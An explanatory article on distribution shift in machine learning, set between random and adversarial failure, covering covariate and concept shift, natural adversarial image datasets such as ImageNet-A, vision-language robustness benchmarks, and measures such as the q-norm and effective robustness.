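# Distribution shift as a middle ground between random and adversarial failure

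## Random, shifted and adversarial conditions

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a system was tested and the conditions in which it is used. The term comes from statistics and machine learning, where a distribution describes everything that might occur and how often each thing occurs. Nearly every AI system undergoes some shift. A hospital buys a diagnostic model developed on another hospital's patients, or a self-driving car trained in one city is used in another. Even when a system stays in one place, the seasons, customers and equipment around it change.

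Engineers have two well-developed ways of thinking about failure. Reliability statistics treats conditions as random draws from a known mix, and computer security treats them as chosen by an opponent. Much everyday use of AI fits neither, because the conditions aren't a representative sample of the test conditions, but nobody is choosing them to make the system fail.

### One set of failures, three probabilities

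Suppose a road camera's software reports whether the way ahead is clear. Its failure set, A, contains every scene the software gets wrong. The tested distribution, P, is the mix of scenes, with their frequencies, from which the makers drew their test cases. The deployment distribution, Q, is the mix the camera encounters on the road. If the software misreads 1 scene in 10,000 under P, then P(A) = 0.0001. This probability depends on both the software and the test mix, so the same software can have a different failure probability under another mix, such as Q.

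If scenes on the road are random draws from P, the test error rate applies there too. The rate is easiest to use when the draws are also independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not affect the next. In 10,000 independent draws, the camera makes one mistake on average and has about a 37% chance of making none. A limit such as one in a million, which US nuclear weapon safety standards set for accidents, likewise means one failure per million draws in the long run. Real scenes are seldom independent. A camera that enters a fog bank sees hundreds of similar frames in a row, so its failures come in bursts even if the long-run average holds.

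Now suppose that all the camera's mistakes happen in fog at dusk. Such scenes make up 1 in 1,000 of the test mix, and the software gets 1 in 10 of them wrong, so its overall error rate in testing is 1 in 10,000. A coastal town installs the camera on a road where fog at dusk makes up 1 in 5 scenes. If the fog there resembles the fog in the tests, the software misreads 1 scene in 50, which is 200 times the tested rate. In a desert town, the rate would be almost zero. This is distribution shift, and the relevant number is Q(A). Nobody chose the coastal road to make A more likely. A can also consist of ordinary scenes. Researchers use the term "natural adversarial example" for an unmodified, naturally occurring input that models reliably get wrong.

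The likelihood ratio links the two rates. It is how many times more common an input is in deployment than in testing, and it equals 200 for the foggy scenes in the coastal town. Q(A) is the sum, over every scene in A, of the scene's probability under P times its likelihood ratio.

An adversary picks inputs because the system fails on them. If the adversary knows one scene in A and can stage it, the attack works every time, whatever the size of A. Suppose the makers improve the software until it misreads only 1 foggy dusk scene in 1,000. The tested rate drops to one in a million and the coastal rate to 1 in 5,000, but an adversary who can still find and stage a scene it misreads succeeds as often as before. Rarer failures take longer to find by trial and error, but an adversary can reuse one for many attacks. The one-in-a-million rate assumes random draws, so it doesn't predict how often the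 system will fail against an adversary.

Much therefore depends on which inputs the adversary can submit. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes a range of attackers. The most constrained receives a random input and may alter it only in ways no human could detect, while the least constrained may submit any input at all. A low failure rate might protect against the more constrained attackers if the few remaining failures are far from ordinary inputs.

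The geometry is discouraging. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, took the failure set of an image classifier (they call it the error set) and derived two quantities from it: the chance that a randomly corrupted image lands inside it, and the distance from a clean image to its nearest member. For a linear classifier, one whose boundary between two answers is a flat plane, a single formula ties them together:

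d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

Here d is the distance to the nearest error, σ is the standard deviation of the random noise in each pixel value, μ is the error rate under that noise, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is 0.23 away from the original image. A small colour image consists of 3,072 numbers, so a typical noisy copy is 5.54 away. The nearest error is thus more than 20 times closer than a typical noisy copy, even though only 1% of noisy copies produce errors. If the error rate falls by a factor of 10,000, to one in a million, the distance to the nearest error grows only to about 0.48, so an adversary has to change the image about twice as much.

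Ford and colleagues measured several neural networks on two standard image collections and found that most test images fell close to the linear prediction, even though the networks are not linear. A network trained on attacks departed furthest from it, with greater distances than predicted.

Adversarial robustness is not the right standard for every application. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019) point out in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* that for a self-driving car with imperfect sensors, the probability of meeting a bad input is what matters, and that proving no bad input exists is typically neither feasible nor necessary. They also give an example in which judging by adversarial robustness would favor the worse system. One network for reading medical scans cannot be fooled by any permitted disturbance on 80% of scans, but ordinary scanner noise often fools it on the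 other 20%. Patients would be better off with a network that withstands 95% of random disturbances overall, even if an adversary could defeat it on many more scans.

### Covariate shift and concept shift

The coastal town is a case of covariate shift, where the frequencies of inputs change but the right answer for each input stays the same. ("Covariate" is a statistical term for an input variable.) For a foggy road with a pedestrian on it, the right answer is "not clear" in either town. Covariate shift can still be severe. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, describes a start-up developing a blood test for a disease that mainly affects older men. Blood from healthy older men was hard to get, so the company collected its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly because they differed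 in age, hormone levels, diet and much else unrelated to the disease, but it would have been of little use on the test's intended patients.

In concept shift, the right answer for the same input changes. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a widely used model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, because it was raising spurious alerts. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) attributes these alerts to the Covid-19 pandemic, which changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. A fever that once suggested a bacterial infection could now suggest a virus instead.

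The figures suggest that the case was less pure than that. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, found that the share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9% three weeks before the hospitals' first Covid-19 case to 21% three weeks after it. Total alerts rose by 43% even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. But the hospitals had also cancelled elective surgery, and the remaining patients were sicker on average. That change in patients would be covariate shift, and it could explain the higher share by itself. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, and alert counts alone cannot show how much of the rise came from covariate shift.

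Under covariate shift, A stays the same and only the weights on its members change, so a tester who knew the likelihood ratios could calculate Q(A) from the old test results. Under concept shift, A itself changes, because an answer that was right last year may be wrong this year even if the software is the same. Dive into Deep Learning gives the extreme case, in which the correct labels for cats and dogs are swapped while the pictures stay exactly the same, so looking at the inputs would not reveal the change. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) concludes that no method can be robust to arbitrary changes in the link between inputs and right answers, and that any remedy needs a later round of learning, for instance from newly labelled examples.

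Both ideas have problems when deployment brings inputs that never occur under P. The likelihood ratio for those inputs is infinite, so reweighting old results cannot help. Concept shift becomes hard even to define. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) shows that the usual measure of it can take any value, because the tested distribution has no right answers for these inputs to compare against. Chen and Xia instead pair deployment inputs with tested inputs, mostly nearby ones, and compare the answers across each pair. This gives a definite number, but it requires deciding which inputs count as near each other.

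### Telling shift from attack

Fog and sabotage can both raise the camera's failure rate, and the rate alone doesn't show which is the cause. Gilmer and colleagues define adversarial examples by intent, as inputs that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake, even if the inputs are not special in themselves. That definition is sensible for security work, but a different remark in the same paper is more useful for stating a probability. Any procedure for producing inputs that ignores the defender's model defines a distribution, however hostile the person running it, and the defender can collect samples from that distribution and learn from them. Once the procedure depends on the model, there is no fixed distribution to sample.

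This suggests testing whether the process that selects the inputs responds to where the system fails. One way is to imagine that the makers fix the current failures and introduce different ones, then ask whether the mix of inputs would change. For example, a car may encounter a stop sign lying on the ground. If the wind blew it over, teaching the car to handle fallen signs does not change how often signs fall, so the failure rate drops permanently. If a vandal knocked it over to cause a crash, the vandal will respond to the same fix by putting a bag over the next sign. The scene is identical in both cases, but only the second is an attack, because the vandal's next choice depends on what the car gets wrong.

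An enemy can be hostile without responding to a system's failures. For example, an enemy force may attack in fog because soldiers see badly in fog, when the defenders' camera happens to work badly in fog too. The enemy is responding to human eyesight, so if the defenders had a camera that worked in fog and failed in snow, the attacks would still come in fog. With respect to the camera this is shift, possibly with a very large likelihood ratio, and Q(A) is a definite number even if nobody knows it. This changes once the enemy starts responding to the camera's failures, which it can do without knowing that the camera exists. With the second camera, a commander might notice that attacks in snow succeed more often and order more of them.

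Loan applications are the opposite case. In *When Words Sweat*, Netzer, Lemaire and Herzenstein (2019) analysed more than 120,000 loan requests on Prosper, an American crowdfunding site, and found that the wording improved predictions of default based on financial and demographic data. Borrowers who later defaulted were more likely to mention their family, God or hardship, and to plead for help. Suppose a lender scores applications on such words, and applicants find out and replace their pleas with statements that they pay their bills on time. The new wording corrects a mistake if the model would have turned down a reliable borrower, but causes one if it wins approval for someone who will default. If the lender switches to other words, the applicants will switch as well. By the response test, this case belongs with attacks, even though most and perhaps all of the applicants mean no harm.

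It also changes what the words indicate, because once everyone writes the approved sentence, it no longer distinguishes the people who repay. *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed*, a 2022 paper on fairness measures, gives the general result that introducing a predictor can itself cause concept shift, even when the mix of inputs has not changed. *Dive into Deep Learning* describes a similar case of a lender who scores applicants on their footwear. It also lists spammers who rewrite their messages to get past a filter as an example of slow drift. Under the response test, the spammers would not belong on that list, because they change their messages in response to what the filter catches, and a better filter only leads them to change their messages again.

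Some staff consult a tool only when they are unsure themselves. They mean the tool no harm and may know nothing about its weaknesses. They are responding to their own doubt, so a replacement tool with different failures would receive the same cases. Their selection is therefore a distribution shift, one of several ways in which ordinary selection can concentrate failures. If the tool also tends to fail on the cases people find hard, Q(A) may be far above P(A). Over time the staff may learn which cases the tool gets wrong and stop bringing them. They would then be responding to its failures, but the failure rate would fall. This would still not be an attack, because an attack must seek out the failures rather than avoid them.

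A bank can count last month's fraudulent applications as easily as a road authority can count foggy evenings. The more slowly attackers adapt, the more useful such a count is. If fraudsters take a year to adapt, last month's count may be a fair guide to next month. But the count depends on the defences in place at the time, and a guarantee about a new system has to hold after attackers have adjusted to that system. Fog may also become more or less common, but not because somebody has improved a camera.

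So where selection does not respond to failure, Q(A) exists, but the buyer of a system usually has test results from P and little or nothing from Q. Any promise about the failure probability under Q therefore needs an assumption connecting Q to P. Without one, the change could be arbitrary, and according to *Dive into Deep Learning*, learning a robust classifier is then impossible. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2018) offers one such assumption, that Q lies within a stated distance of P. Its bound on average loss covers every Q within that distance and does not apply to any Q further away. Someone still has to choose the distance and give evidence for it.

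## Naturally occurring inputs that models get wrong

Researchers have collected thousands of real photographs that image classifiers reliably get wrong. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) introduced the term for them in *Natural Adversarial Examples*. The photographs are unretouched and show familiar things such as dragonflies, candles and alligators, and people can usually say what is in them.

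Most research on adversarial examples studies deliberately altered inputs. An attacker takes a picture that the model classifies correctly and shifts each pixel value slightly, in whichever direction raises the model's error. The picture looks the same to a person, but the model gives a different answer. A camera is very unlikely to produce that exact pattern of changes. However, a model can also misclassify an unaltered photograph of a dragonfly against an unusual background, and people may take similar photographs in ordinary use.

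The word "adversarial" in the name refers to how researchers choose the pictures. They keep a photograph because a particular model gets it wrong, even if the photographer never meant to fool a model. For later models, the collection is a fixed set of unusual pictures that were not chosen for their mistakes. Much of the disagreement over what the scores mean comes from this difference.

### Building ImageNet-A and ImageNet-O

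The standard version of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, has 1,000 classes. Its test pictures tend to be clear close-ups, which may make classifiers look better than they are. To collect harder pictures, Hendrycks and colleagues chose 200 of the classes so that any mistake among them would be glaring, like mistaking a Persian cat for a candle, rather than uninformative, like mixing up two breeds of terrier. They also left out classes that overlap, such as "bee" and "honeycomb". Then they downloaded photographs of the 200 classes from several sites, including iNaturalist, where users label pictures of wildlife, and the photo-sharing site Flickr.

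The researchers filtered the photographs using two versions of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. Each version classified ten crops of every photograph. The researchers deleted a photograph if either version got any crop right or gave the right class more than 15% confidence. Some mistakes, such as confusing Persian cats with lynxes, came up far too often, so the researchers allowed each kind of mistake at most 15 places on the shortlist. Finally, they went through the shortlist by hand and kept clear pictures that showed only one of the classes.

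To choose dragonfly images for ImageNet-A, the researchers began with 81,413 photographs. A basic filter left 8,925, and a shortlist cut these to 1,452. They picked 80, though they could have picked hundreds more. The full dataset has 7,500 photographs across 200 classes. Building it required a very large pool of photographs, because if the researchers had used only ImageNet's own test set, some classes would have had none left after the first round.

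Their second collection, ImageNet-O, tests whether a classifier's confidence drops on unfamiliar inputs. The researchers took a larger version of ImageNet, removed the standard 1,000 classes, and kept pictures that ResNet-50 still assigned to one of those classes with high confidence. They then picked 2,000 by hand. These pictures never occur under P, and a classifier trained only on the 1,000 classes has no correct label for them, so it should report low confidence.

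On ordinary ImageNet photographs of the 200 classes, classifiers of that period usually got more than 90% right. On ImageNet-A, DenseNet-121, which has a different design and played no part in the filtering, got about 2% right. Two other unrelated designs, VGG-16 and SqueezeNet, got 2.6% and 1.1%. Results were similar on ImageNet-O, where DenseNet-121 scored 16.1% on a measure of how well confidence separates familiar objects from unfamiliar ones. Random guessing scores about 16.7% on this measure, and perfect separation scores 100%.

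Hendrycks and colleagues then looked for ways to raise the scores. The table gives their results for ImageNet-A, some from a 2021 revision of the paper.

| Network | What differs from a standard ResNet-50 | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Nothing | 2.17% |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial training | 1.68% |
| ResNet-50 | About ten times more training data | 11.41% |
| ResNet-50 with Squeeze-and-Excitation | A form of self-attention, which helps to relate distant parts of a picture | 6.17% |
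| ResNet-152 | About three times as many layers | 6.05% |
| Res2Net-152 | More layers, and a design that combines detail at several scales | 22.4% |
| DeiT-base | A transformer, the type of network behind most language models | 28.2% |

Adversarial training, which trains a network on pictures with crafted changes so that it learns to resist them, lowered the score here. In an earlier experiment with another network, it raised accuracy on ImageNet-A from 1.31% to 2.69%, but accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 89% to 82%. In both cases it made little difference to the hard photographs, as one would expect if the photographs are hard for reasons unrelated to small pixel changes. More data and better designs helped more, although the best network in the table still misclassified over 70% of the pictures.

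### Why different models make the same mistakes

DenseNet-121 misclassifies about 98% of ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because ResNet-50 got them wrong. If the two networks made mistakes independently, DenseNet-121 would have classified more than 90% correctly. The selection exaggerates the connection somewhat, because it kept only photographs on which ResNet-50 was badly wrong and discarded the near misses. Even so, the gap is far too large to be explained by errors peculiar to ResNet-50. The photographs must have something in common that makes them hard for many networks.

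One possible explanation is that the networks all learned from the same pictures. Hendrycks and colleagues tested a version of this by training a network on ImageNet pictures with their textures replaced by those of paintings. Its accuracy on ImageNet-A was 2.1%, compared with 1.3% for a network of the same design trained on the original pictures. But the altered pictures still showed the same objects in the same places, so the experiment does not rule out shared gaps in the training data.

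After looking through tens of thousands of candidates, the researchers also described the mistakes they saw. Some came from colour and texture, as when one classifier labelled a black and white dragonfly a skunk. Others came from the surroundings. The networks associated snow with shovels and hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds, and would report a shovel or a hummingbird when only the snow or the feeder was present. Small changes of scene could also change the predicted label, which switched between cliff, lynx and fox squirrel in successive frames of an alligator swimming.

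Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, argued that backgrounds are an important reason models misclassify pictures in ImageNet-A. These pictures have larger, more cluttered or stranger backgrounds than ordinary ImageNet pictures, such as a fox in a small corner of the frame or a stingray lying on the shore. The researchers took 100 pictures at random and mapped which regions had most influenced a network's answer. In about 70% of the pictures the network got wrong, those regions did not overlap the object.

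They then had volunteers crop the pictures closely around the object, which raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 0% to 25%. When they kept the object at roughly its original size, so that only the background changed, accuracy reached 17%, and they attributed the rest of the gain to the object appearing larger. However, the filter had already removed every picture ResNet-50 could recognise, so its score could only go up, and almost any alteration might have raised it. EfficientNet-B7 is better evidence because nobody had used it as a filter. Cropping raised its accuracy from 38% to 49%, so the background does matter, but the network still got about half the cropped pictures wrong.

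Object detectors, which find and label every object in a scene, can make confident errors on ordinary photographs. For *Natural Adversarial Objects* (Lau, Kim and colleagues, 2021), the researchers ran a detector called EfficientDet-D7 on OpenImages, a large public photograph collection, and found 43,860 pictures with at least one confident error. Five people then checked each case, and the researchers discarded pictures with wrong labels or with blurred or partly hidden objects, which left 7,934. The detector's mean average precision, which combines how many objects it finds with how many of its detections are right, was 53.4 out of 100 on a standard test set and 13.6 on these pictures. Six other detectors also did much worse on these pictures than on standard ones, and four of them scored below EfficientDet-D7.

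When Lau and colleagues replaced the backgrounds, a detector's confidence hardly changed. Shuffling patches within an object until its shape was barely recognisable also had only a modest effect. The detectors were relying on local texture and small parts. One of them labelled a shark an airplane because of its fin, and still did so after the researchers scrambled the shark. The underwater setting made an airplane unlikely, so the detector would have done better to give the background more weight. These detectors paid too little attention to surroundings, although classifiers often paid too much.

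The detectors were trained on a collection of pictures built around 80 kinds of object. Fish were not among them, so the collection contained few underwater photographs. The detectors took fish for birds, insects for umbrellas and vans for trucks. Lau and colleagues mapped the pictures by visual similarity and found that their hard cases clustered in regions with few training pictures, much as the road camera's errors clustered in fog. A diver's camera would encounter one of these clusters on every dive. A second system from a different maker may fail on the same inputs as the first, which limits how much a buyer of safety equipment can gain from redundancy.

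### The objection to filtering

A sceptic can object that ResNet-50's errors on ImageNet-A are circular evidence, because the researchers kept only pictures that the model got wrong. Li and colleagues list its accuracy on the dataset as 0.00%, the only figure possible after that filtering.

Worse, filtering a test set for a model's failures would give the same result even for a very good system. Suppose one road camera misreads 1 scene in 100 and another misreads 1 in a million. A researcher could collect 7,500 failures of each, which would take about 750,000 scenes for the first camera and 7.5 billion for the second. Both cameras would then score zero on their own collections. A filtered test set contains only failures, so the failure probability on it is 1 by design, whatever the failure probability P(A) is on the original distribution.

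This objection is right as far as it goes, so ImageNet-A scores can't be read as failure rates. The scores are also unreliable for ranking models, because a filter based on ResNet-50 may lower the scores of similar networks more. The effect is probably not large, since VGG-16, which has a quite different design, scored lower than ResNet-152. Collections not filtered against a model are still fairer for comparisons, and a study of 204 image models uses several.

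The objection does not explain the scores of networks that were not used in the filtering. The procedure did not select images because DenseNet-121 got them wrong, and DenseNet-121 would not have failed so often unless it misclassified many of the same images as ResNet-50.

Li and colleagues also questioned whether the pictures are fair. A few have bad labels. One labeled "ambulance" contains no ambulance, and another shows both a pug and a basketball, so either answer could be right. The volunteers removed 127 such pictures, under 2% of the total, which is too few to explain the low scores. Tiny objects are a more serious complaint, because people cannot make out some of them either, and a classifier inside a larger system often receives a picture that another component has already cropped.

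To deal with this, Li and colleagues made a new collection of 3,286 closely cropped pictures, ImageNet-A-Plus. Four people took a qualifying test on ordinary ImageNet pictures, and the two who passed scored 79.5% and 76.7% on 600 pictures from the new collection. The best network tested got about 50% on the full collection. People are clearly better, but they still missed more than a fifth of the pictures. The networks also did worse on the pictures that one or both people got wrong. Some of these pictures are simply difficult, so a model's failure on them isn't always a sign of a blind spot that people lack.

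### Vision-language models

The 2019 scores are out of date. In 2021, Li and colleagues cited a larger network that reached 83.7% on ImageNet-A after training on a huge number of photographs from outside ImageNet. They warned that such photographs may come from the same websites as the test pictures. Some of the improvement could therefore come from networks having seen the test pictures, or very similar ones, during training.

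Many newer systems are vision-language models, which learn from pictures and text. CLIP, an influential early one, learned to match pictures with captions, and can classify a photograph by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a dragonfly". In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) audited 22 vision-language models, including several versions of CLIP. The newer SigLIP2 models did best overall and stayed more focused on the main object in cluttered scenes. Robust CLIP, which was also trained to resist crafted pixel changes, averaged 34% on ImageNet-A and did worse than ordinary CLIP.

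That result fits the earlier finding that resistance to crafted changes doesn't carry over to natural difficulty, and suggests that the training can do harm. AdvProp, a training scheme that uses altered pictures as additional examples, is at least one exception. It raised EfficientNet-B7's accuracy on ImageNet-A from about 38% to 45%, so the details of the training evidently matter. The audit by Jia and colleagues also included objects with misleading words attached to them and computer-generated scenes that an algorithm had optimised to fool classifiers. The models did badly on many of these too, but these inputs were designed to cause errors, so they are weaker evidence about what a camera would encounter by chance.

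ImageNet-A consists of photographs selected because ResNet-50 misclassified them. A model from 2026 has little in common with ResNet-50, so its errors on ImageNet-A are less a result of that selection. This makes ImageNet-A a better test in one respect than it used to be, but it is also an easier one, and researchers have built harder tests.

*NaturalBench* (2024) is a collection of 10,000 questions about unaltered photographs. The researchers searched for pairs of similar photographs whose captions CLIP or a related model, BLIP-2, had matched to the wrong photograph. ChatGPT then wrote questions that should have different answers for the two photographs, and people checked the answers. A typical question is whether two people are looking in the same direction. Each test item has two photographs and two questions, and a model earns a point only if it answers both questions correctly for both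 photographs. A model that always answers "yes" therefore earns nothing, and random guessing on yes-or-no questions succeeds about 1 time in 16.

People scored above 90%. Of the 55 models tested, even leading ones such as GPT-4o trailed people by 50 to 70 points. Part of that gap comes from the strict scoring. A model that answered each question correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors, would get all four right only 41% of the time. Models also often gave the same answer whichever picture they received, which suggests that they were relying on the wording of the question. The models date from around 2024, so the scores don't show how the best systems of 2026 would do.

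The filtering objection is weaker here, because the researchers did not select questions that the tested models had got wrong. It still partly applies, because some of those models, such as LLaVA, use CLIP's image component, and the researchers used CLIP to help choose the pictures. Training on similar questions helped but did not close the gap with people. GPT-4o gained about 10 points and was still far behind.

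A second audit, *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026), degraded ordinary test pictures in ways that cameras and software might. It applied 49 kinds of change, including fog, blur, compression and rotation, mostly at three strengths, for 133 settings in all. The changes are artificial, but the researchers chose them without reference to any model's errors, so they are a form of shift by the response test. On a test of visual understanding, nine open-weight models, whose trained networks are published for anyone to run, got between 85% and 91% of the undamaged pictures right.

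Most of the mild changes barely affected accuracy, but a few lowered it substantially. The worst setting lowered each model's accuracy by between 26 and 34 percentage points. Depending on the model, between 5 and 13 of the 133 settings reduced accuracy by more than a tenth of its original value. An observer could not have identified the harmful settings by eye. A severe loss of brightness lowered the models' accuracy by 1.6 points on average, while a mild blur like that of textured glass lowered it by 8.1. Some of the largest losses came from enlarging pictures, which ordinary software may do automatically before a model receives them. A company with such a step in its system would apply it to every picture, and an average over all 133 settings would not show the resulting loss.

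### How often hard inputs occur

None of these scores is a failure rate for a system in use. The dragonfly fraction, 80 pictures out of 81,413 or about 1 in 1,000, depends on how the researchers ran the search. They stopped at 80 when they could have had hundreds more, and they limited the number of times each mistake could appear.

Filtering can yield a failure rate if researchers record how many inputs they searched and keep every failure they find. Lau and colleagues came closer to doing this. They drew their pictures from a part of OpenImages that has about 1.9 million photographs. If EfficientDet-D7 processed all of them, it made an apparent confident error in about 2.3%, and about 1 photograph in 240 remained after human checks. The second figure excludes objects the detector missed altogether, less confident errors, and objects that were blurred or partly hidden, so it is too low as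 an estimate of all the detector's mistakes but reasonable for the flagrant ones.

The count is also specific to OpenImages, whose mix of subjects depends on what people photograph and choose to share. An aquarium using the same detector would have fish in nearly every frame, and its owners could not use either percentage to predict how often the detector would report a bird.

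## Whether natural shift lies between the average and the worst case

Calling distribution shift a middle ground suggests that it lies on a line between random and adversarial failure. If it does, a buyer could measure a system's failure rate in ordinary tests and under attack, and expect the rate in use to fall between the two. A remedy that works against an adversary should also work against natural changes such as fog, which aren't chosen to cause mistakes. A system could meet the first expectation, about severity, without meeting the second, about remedies.

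### A scale from the average to the worst case

Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, proposed a scale of this kind. They start with a picture and a distribution of possible changes to it, such as random noise of limited size. Each changed copy gives a loss, a number that is larger the more wrong the model's answer is. Researchers usually report either the average loss over the copies or the largest loss an attack can find. Both are special cases of a formula called the q-norm:

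q-norm = (average of loss^q)^(1/q)

At q = 1 this is the ordinary average. Higher values of q give large losses more weight, and as q grows without limit, the result approaches the largest loss. Rice and colleagues calculate the q-norm for each test picture and then average over the pictures.

Suppose the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and a model gets 1% of the changed copies of a picture wrong. Raising 0 or 1 to a power changes nothing, so the q-norm of the loss is 0.01^(1/q). That is 0.01 at q = 1, 0.1 at q = 2 and 0.63 at q = 10. For a model that gets one in a million copies wrong, the q-norms at the same values of q are 0.000001, 0.001 and 0.25. Both models' q-norms approach 1 as q increases, because the limit is the worst-case loss, which is 1 if there is even one failure for an attacker to find.

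Rice and colleagues' result about the worst case covers only smooth losses, so this example does not strictly fit it. With a loss of 0 or 1, a model might fail on only one copy, which has zero probability. An attacker could still use that copy, but the q-norm would be 0 however large q is.

The middle of the scale is useful because both ends can mislead. Gaussian (bell-curve) noise has no maximum size, so in the worst case it could turn a picture into any other picture. The average, by contrast, is barely affected by a small region of very bad copies. An intermediate q gives such a region some weight without letting one extremely rare copy determine the result.

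The q-norm is hard to estimate when q is high because it depends on copies that a random sample will probably miss. Rice and colleagues therefore used a sampler that begins with ordinary random copies and gradually shifts towards those with higher losses. The geometric mean of the sampled copies' losses estimates the q-norm. They tried this on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and compared three ways of training a network.

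| Training | q = 1 | q = 10 | q = 100 | q = 1,000 | Largest loss an attack found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.453 | 0.841 | 2.718 | 4.991 | 18.142 |
| With random noise | 0.405 | 0.546 | 1.490 | 3.140 | 14.240 |
| Adversarial | 0.733 | 0.734 | 0.743 | 0.796 | 1.411 |

The noise-trained network is best at q = 1 and q = 10. The adversarially trained network is best from q = 100 upwards, but has the highest average loss of the three. A buyer would therefore have to know which values of q matter before choosing between these two networks.

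The last two columns suggest that attacks find inputs that random noise would practically never produce. If even one noisy copy in a million had been as bad as the copies the attack found, the standard network's q-norm at q = 1,000 would be at least 17.9. The estimate is 5.0, although the sampler may have missed some bad copies.

The average and the worst case are much closer when a photograph can change in only a few ways. Rice and colleagues also flipped, rotated, resized and cropped the photographs within narrow limits. The standard network's loss was 0.44 on average, 4.9 at q = 1,000 and 5.6 at the worst setting their search found.

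Networks can be trained for the middle of the scale, at least on easy problems. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a network trained at q = 1,000 had a lower average loss than one trained with noise (0.024 against 0.032) and a much lower loss under attack (1.6 against 7.4). An adversarially trained network had an even lower loss under attack, at 0.27. On CIFAR-10, training this way was difficult because the sampling needed so much computation.

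### Random noise and attacks

Geometry gives a reason to put noise and attacks on one scale. Under the flat-boundary formula of Ford and colleagues, the nearest error is much closer to a picture than a typical noisy copy is. The gap is wider for larger pictures because the size of the noise grows with the number of pixels, while the distance to the nearest error does not. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet classifiers, consists of 150,528 numbers, so with a standard deviation of 0.1 a typical noisy copy is about 39 away. The nearest error is about 170 times closer at a 1% error rate, and about 80 times closer at one in a million.

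Ford and colleagues added noise to an ImageNet photograph, and a classifier labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies as a miniature poodle. A typical copy was at a distance of about 31 from the original. The formula predicted a poodle error at a distance of 0.25, and an attack found one at 0.19. A second attack, for which any wrong label counted, found an error at 0.024.

For noisy pictures, the assumption of a flat boundary is unnecessary. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that if a model gets a fraction μ of noisy copies wrong, at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σ Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error, whatever the shape of the model's failure set. A flat boundary keeps errors as far away as this bound allows. Engineers therefore cannot keep errors far from noisy pictures unless they make errors in noise extremely rare. The theorem doesn't cover the distance from the original, clean picture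 to an error, so the evidence for that distance comes from measurements.

Although the two kinds of error are closely linked, a remedy for one may not work for the other. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 13 training methods across 229 models and found that adversarial training generally helps against both random noise and attacks, while training on noise does little against attacks. A CIFAR-10 network trained on random noise kept 99.1% of its correct answers under added noise, but got nothing right under a strong set of attacks. An adversarially trained network of the same design kept 99.6% of its correct answers under noise and classified 46% of pictures correctly under attack. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) also describes noise training as leaving almost no worst-case robustness.

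Zhang and colleagues conclude that resistance to noise comes "for free" with adversarial training. But their noise score counts only pictures that a network classified correctly before noise was added, which was 84% for the adversarially trained network and 94% for the noise-trained one. Multiplying each network's noise score by that percentage gives about 84% of noisy pictures right after adversarial training and 93% after noise training. With noise four times as strong, adversarial training leads by 80% to 66%, but a network trained on Gaussian instead of uniform noise also reaches 80%. Adversarial training does help against noise, but it lowers accuracy on clean pictures, and ordinary noise training can do as well or better when no one is attacking.

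Even among artificial changes, how much robustness carries over depends on the kind of change. Ford and colleagues tested their networks on 15 kinds of image damage, each at five strengths. Noise training and adversarial training both raised the average score but worsened results in fog and at low contrast. At the lowest contrast, adversarial training reduced a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 85.7% to 55.3%. Noise training raised an ImageNet network's accuracy in Gaussian noise from 40% to 68%, but lowered it in simulated fog from 60% to 54%. One possible reason is that noise disrupts fine detail, so the network learns to rely on broad differences in brightness, which fog washes out.

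The noise-trained ImageNet network classified 57% of severely noisy pictures correctly, but only 10% after the same pictures were compressed as JPEG files, a change people can hardly see.

Noise tests are still useful for exposing false defences. Ford and colleagues checked several published defences that later proved ineffective against attacks, and none of them improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. The check isn't perfect, because one adversarially trained MNIST network did resist small attacks better but was no more accurate in noise.

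### Artificial changes and natural shift

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested whether resistance to artificial changes, such as fog added by software, predicts performance on new, unmodified photographs. They evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. The natural shifts included ImageNetV2, a new test set made by repeating the original procedure, and ObjectNet, which shows household and other objects in varied scenes.

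A better model usually does better everywhere, so accuracy on the new photographs is a poor measure of robustness by itself. Suppose one model drops from 80% on the old test to 75% on the new one, and another drops from 90% to 76%. The second has the higher score on the new test, but it lost far more. Taori and colleagues fitted a curve through 78 models with standard training to predict new accuracy from old accuracy. They call a model's distance above this curve its effective robustness:

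effective robustness = accuracy on the new test − accuracy predicted from the old test

They also measured how much the special training changed each model's accuracy on the new test, and called this change "relative robustness". A remedy should improve both numbers, because a method could improve the first alone by lowering accuracy on the old test more than on the new one.

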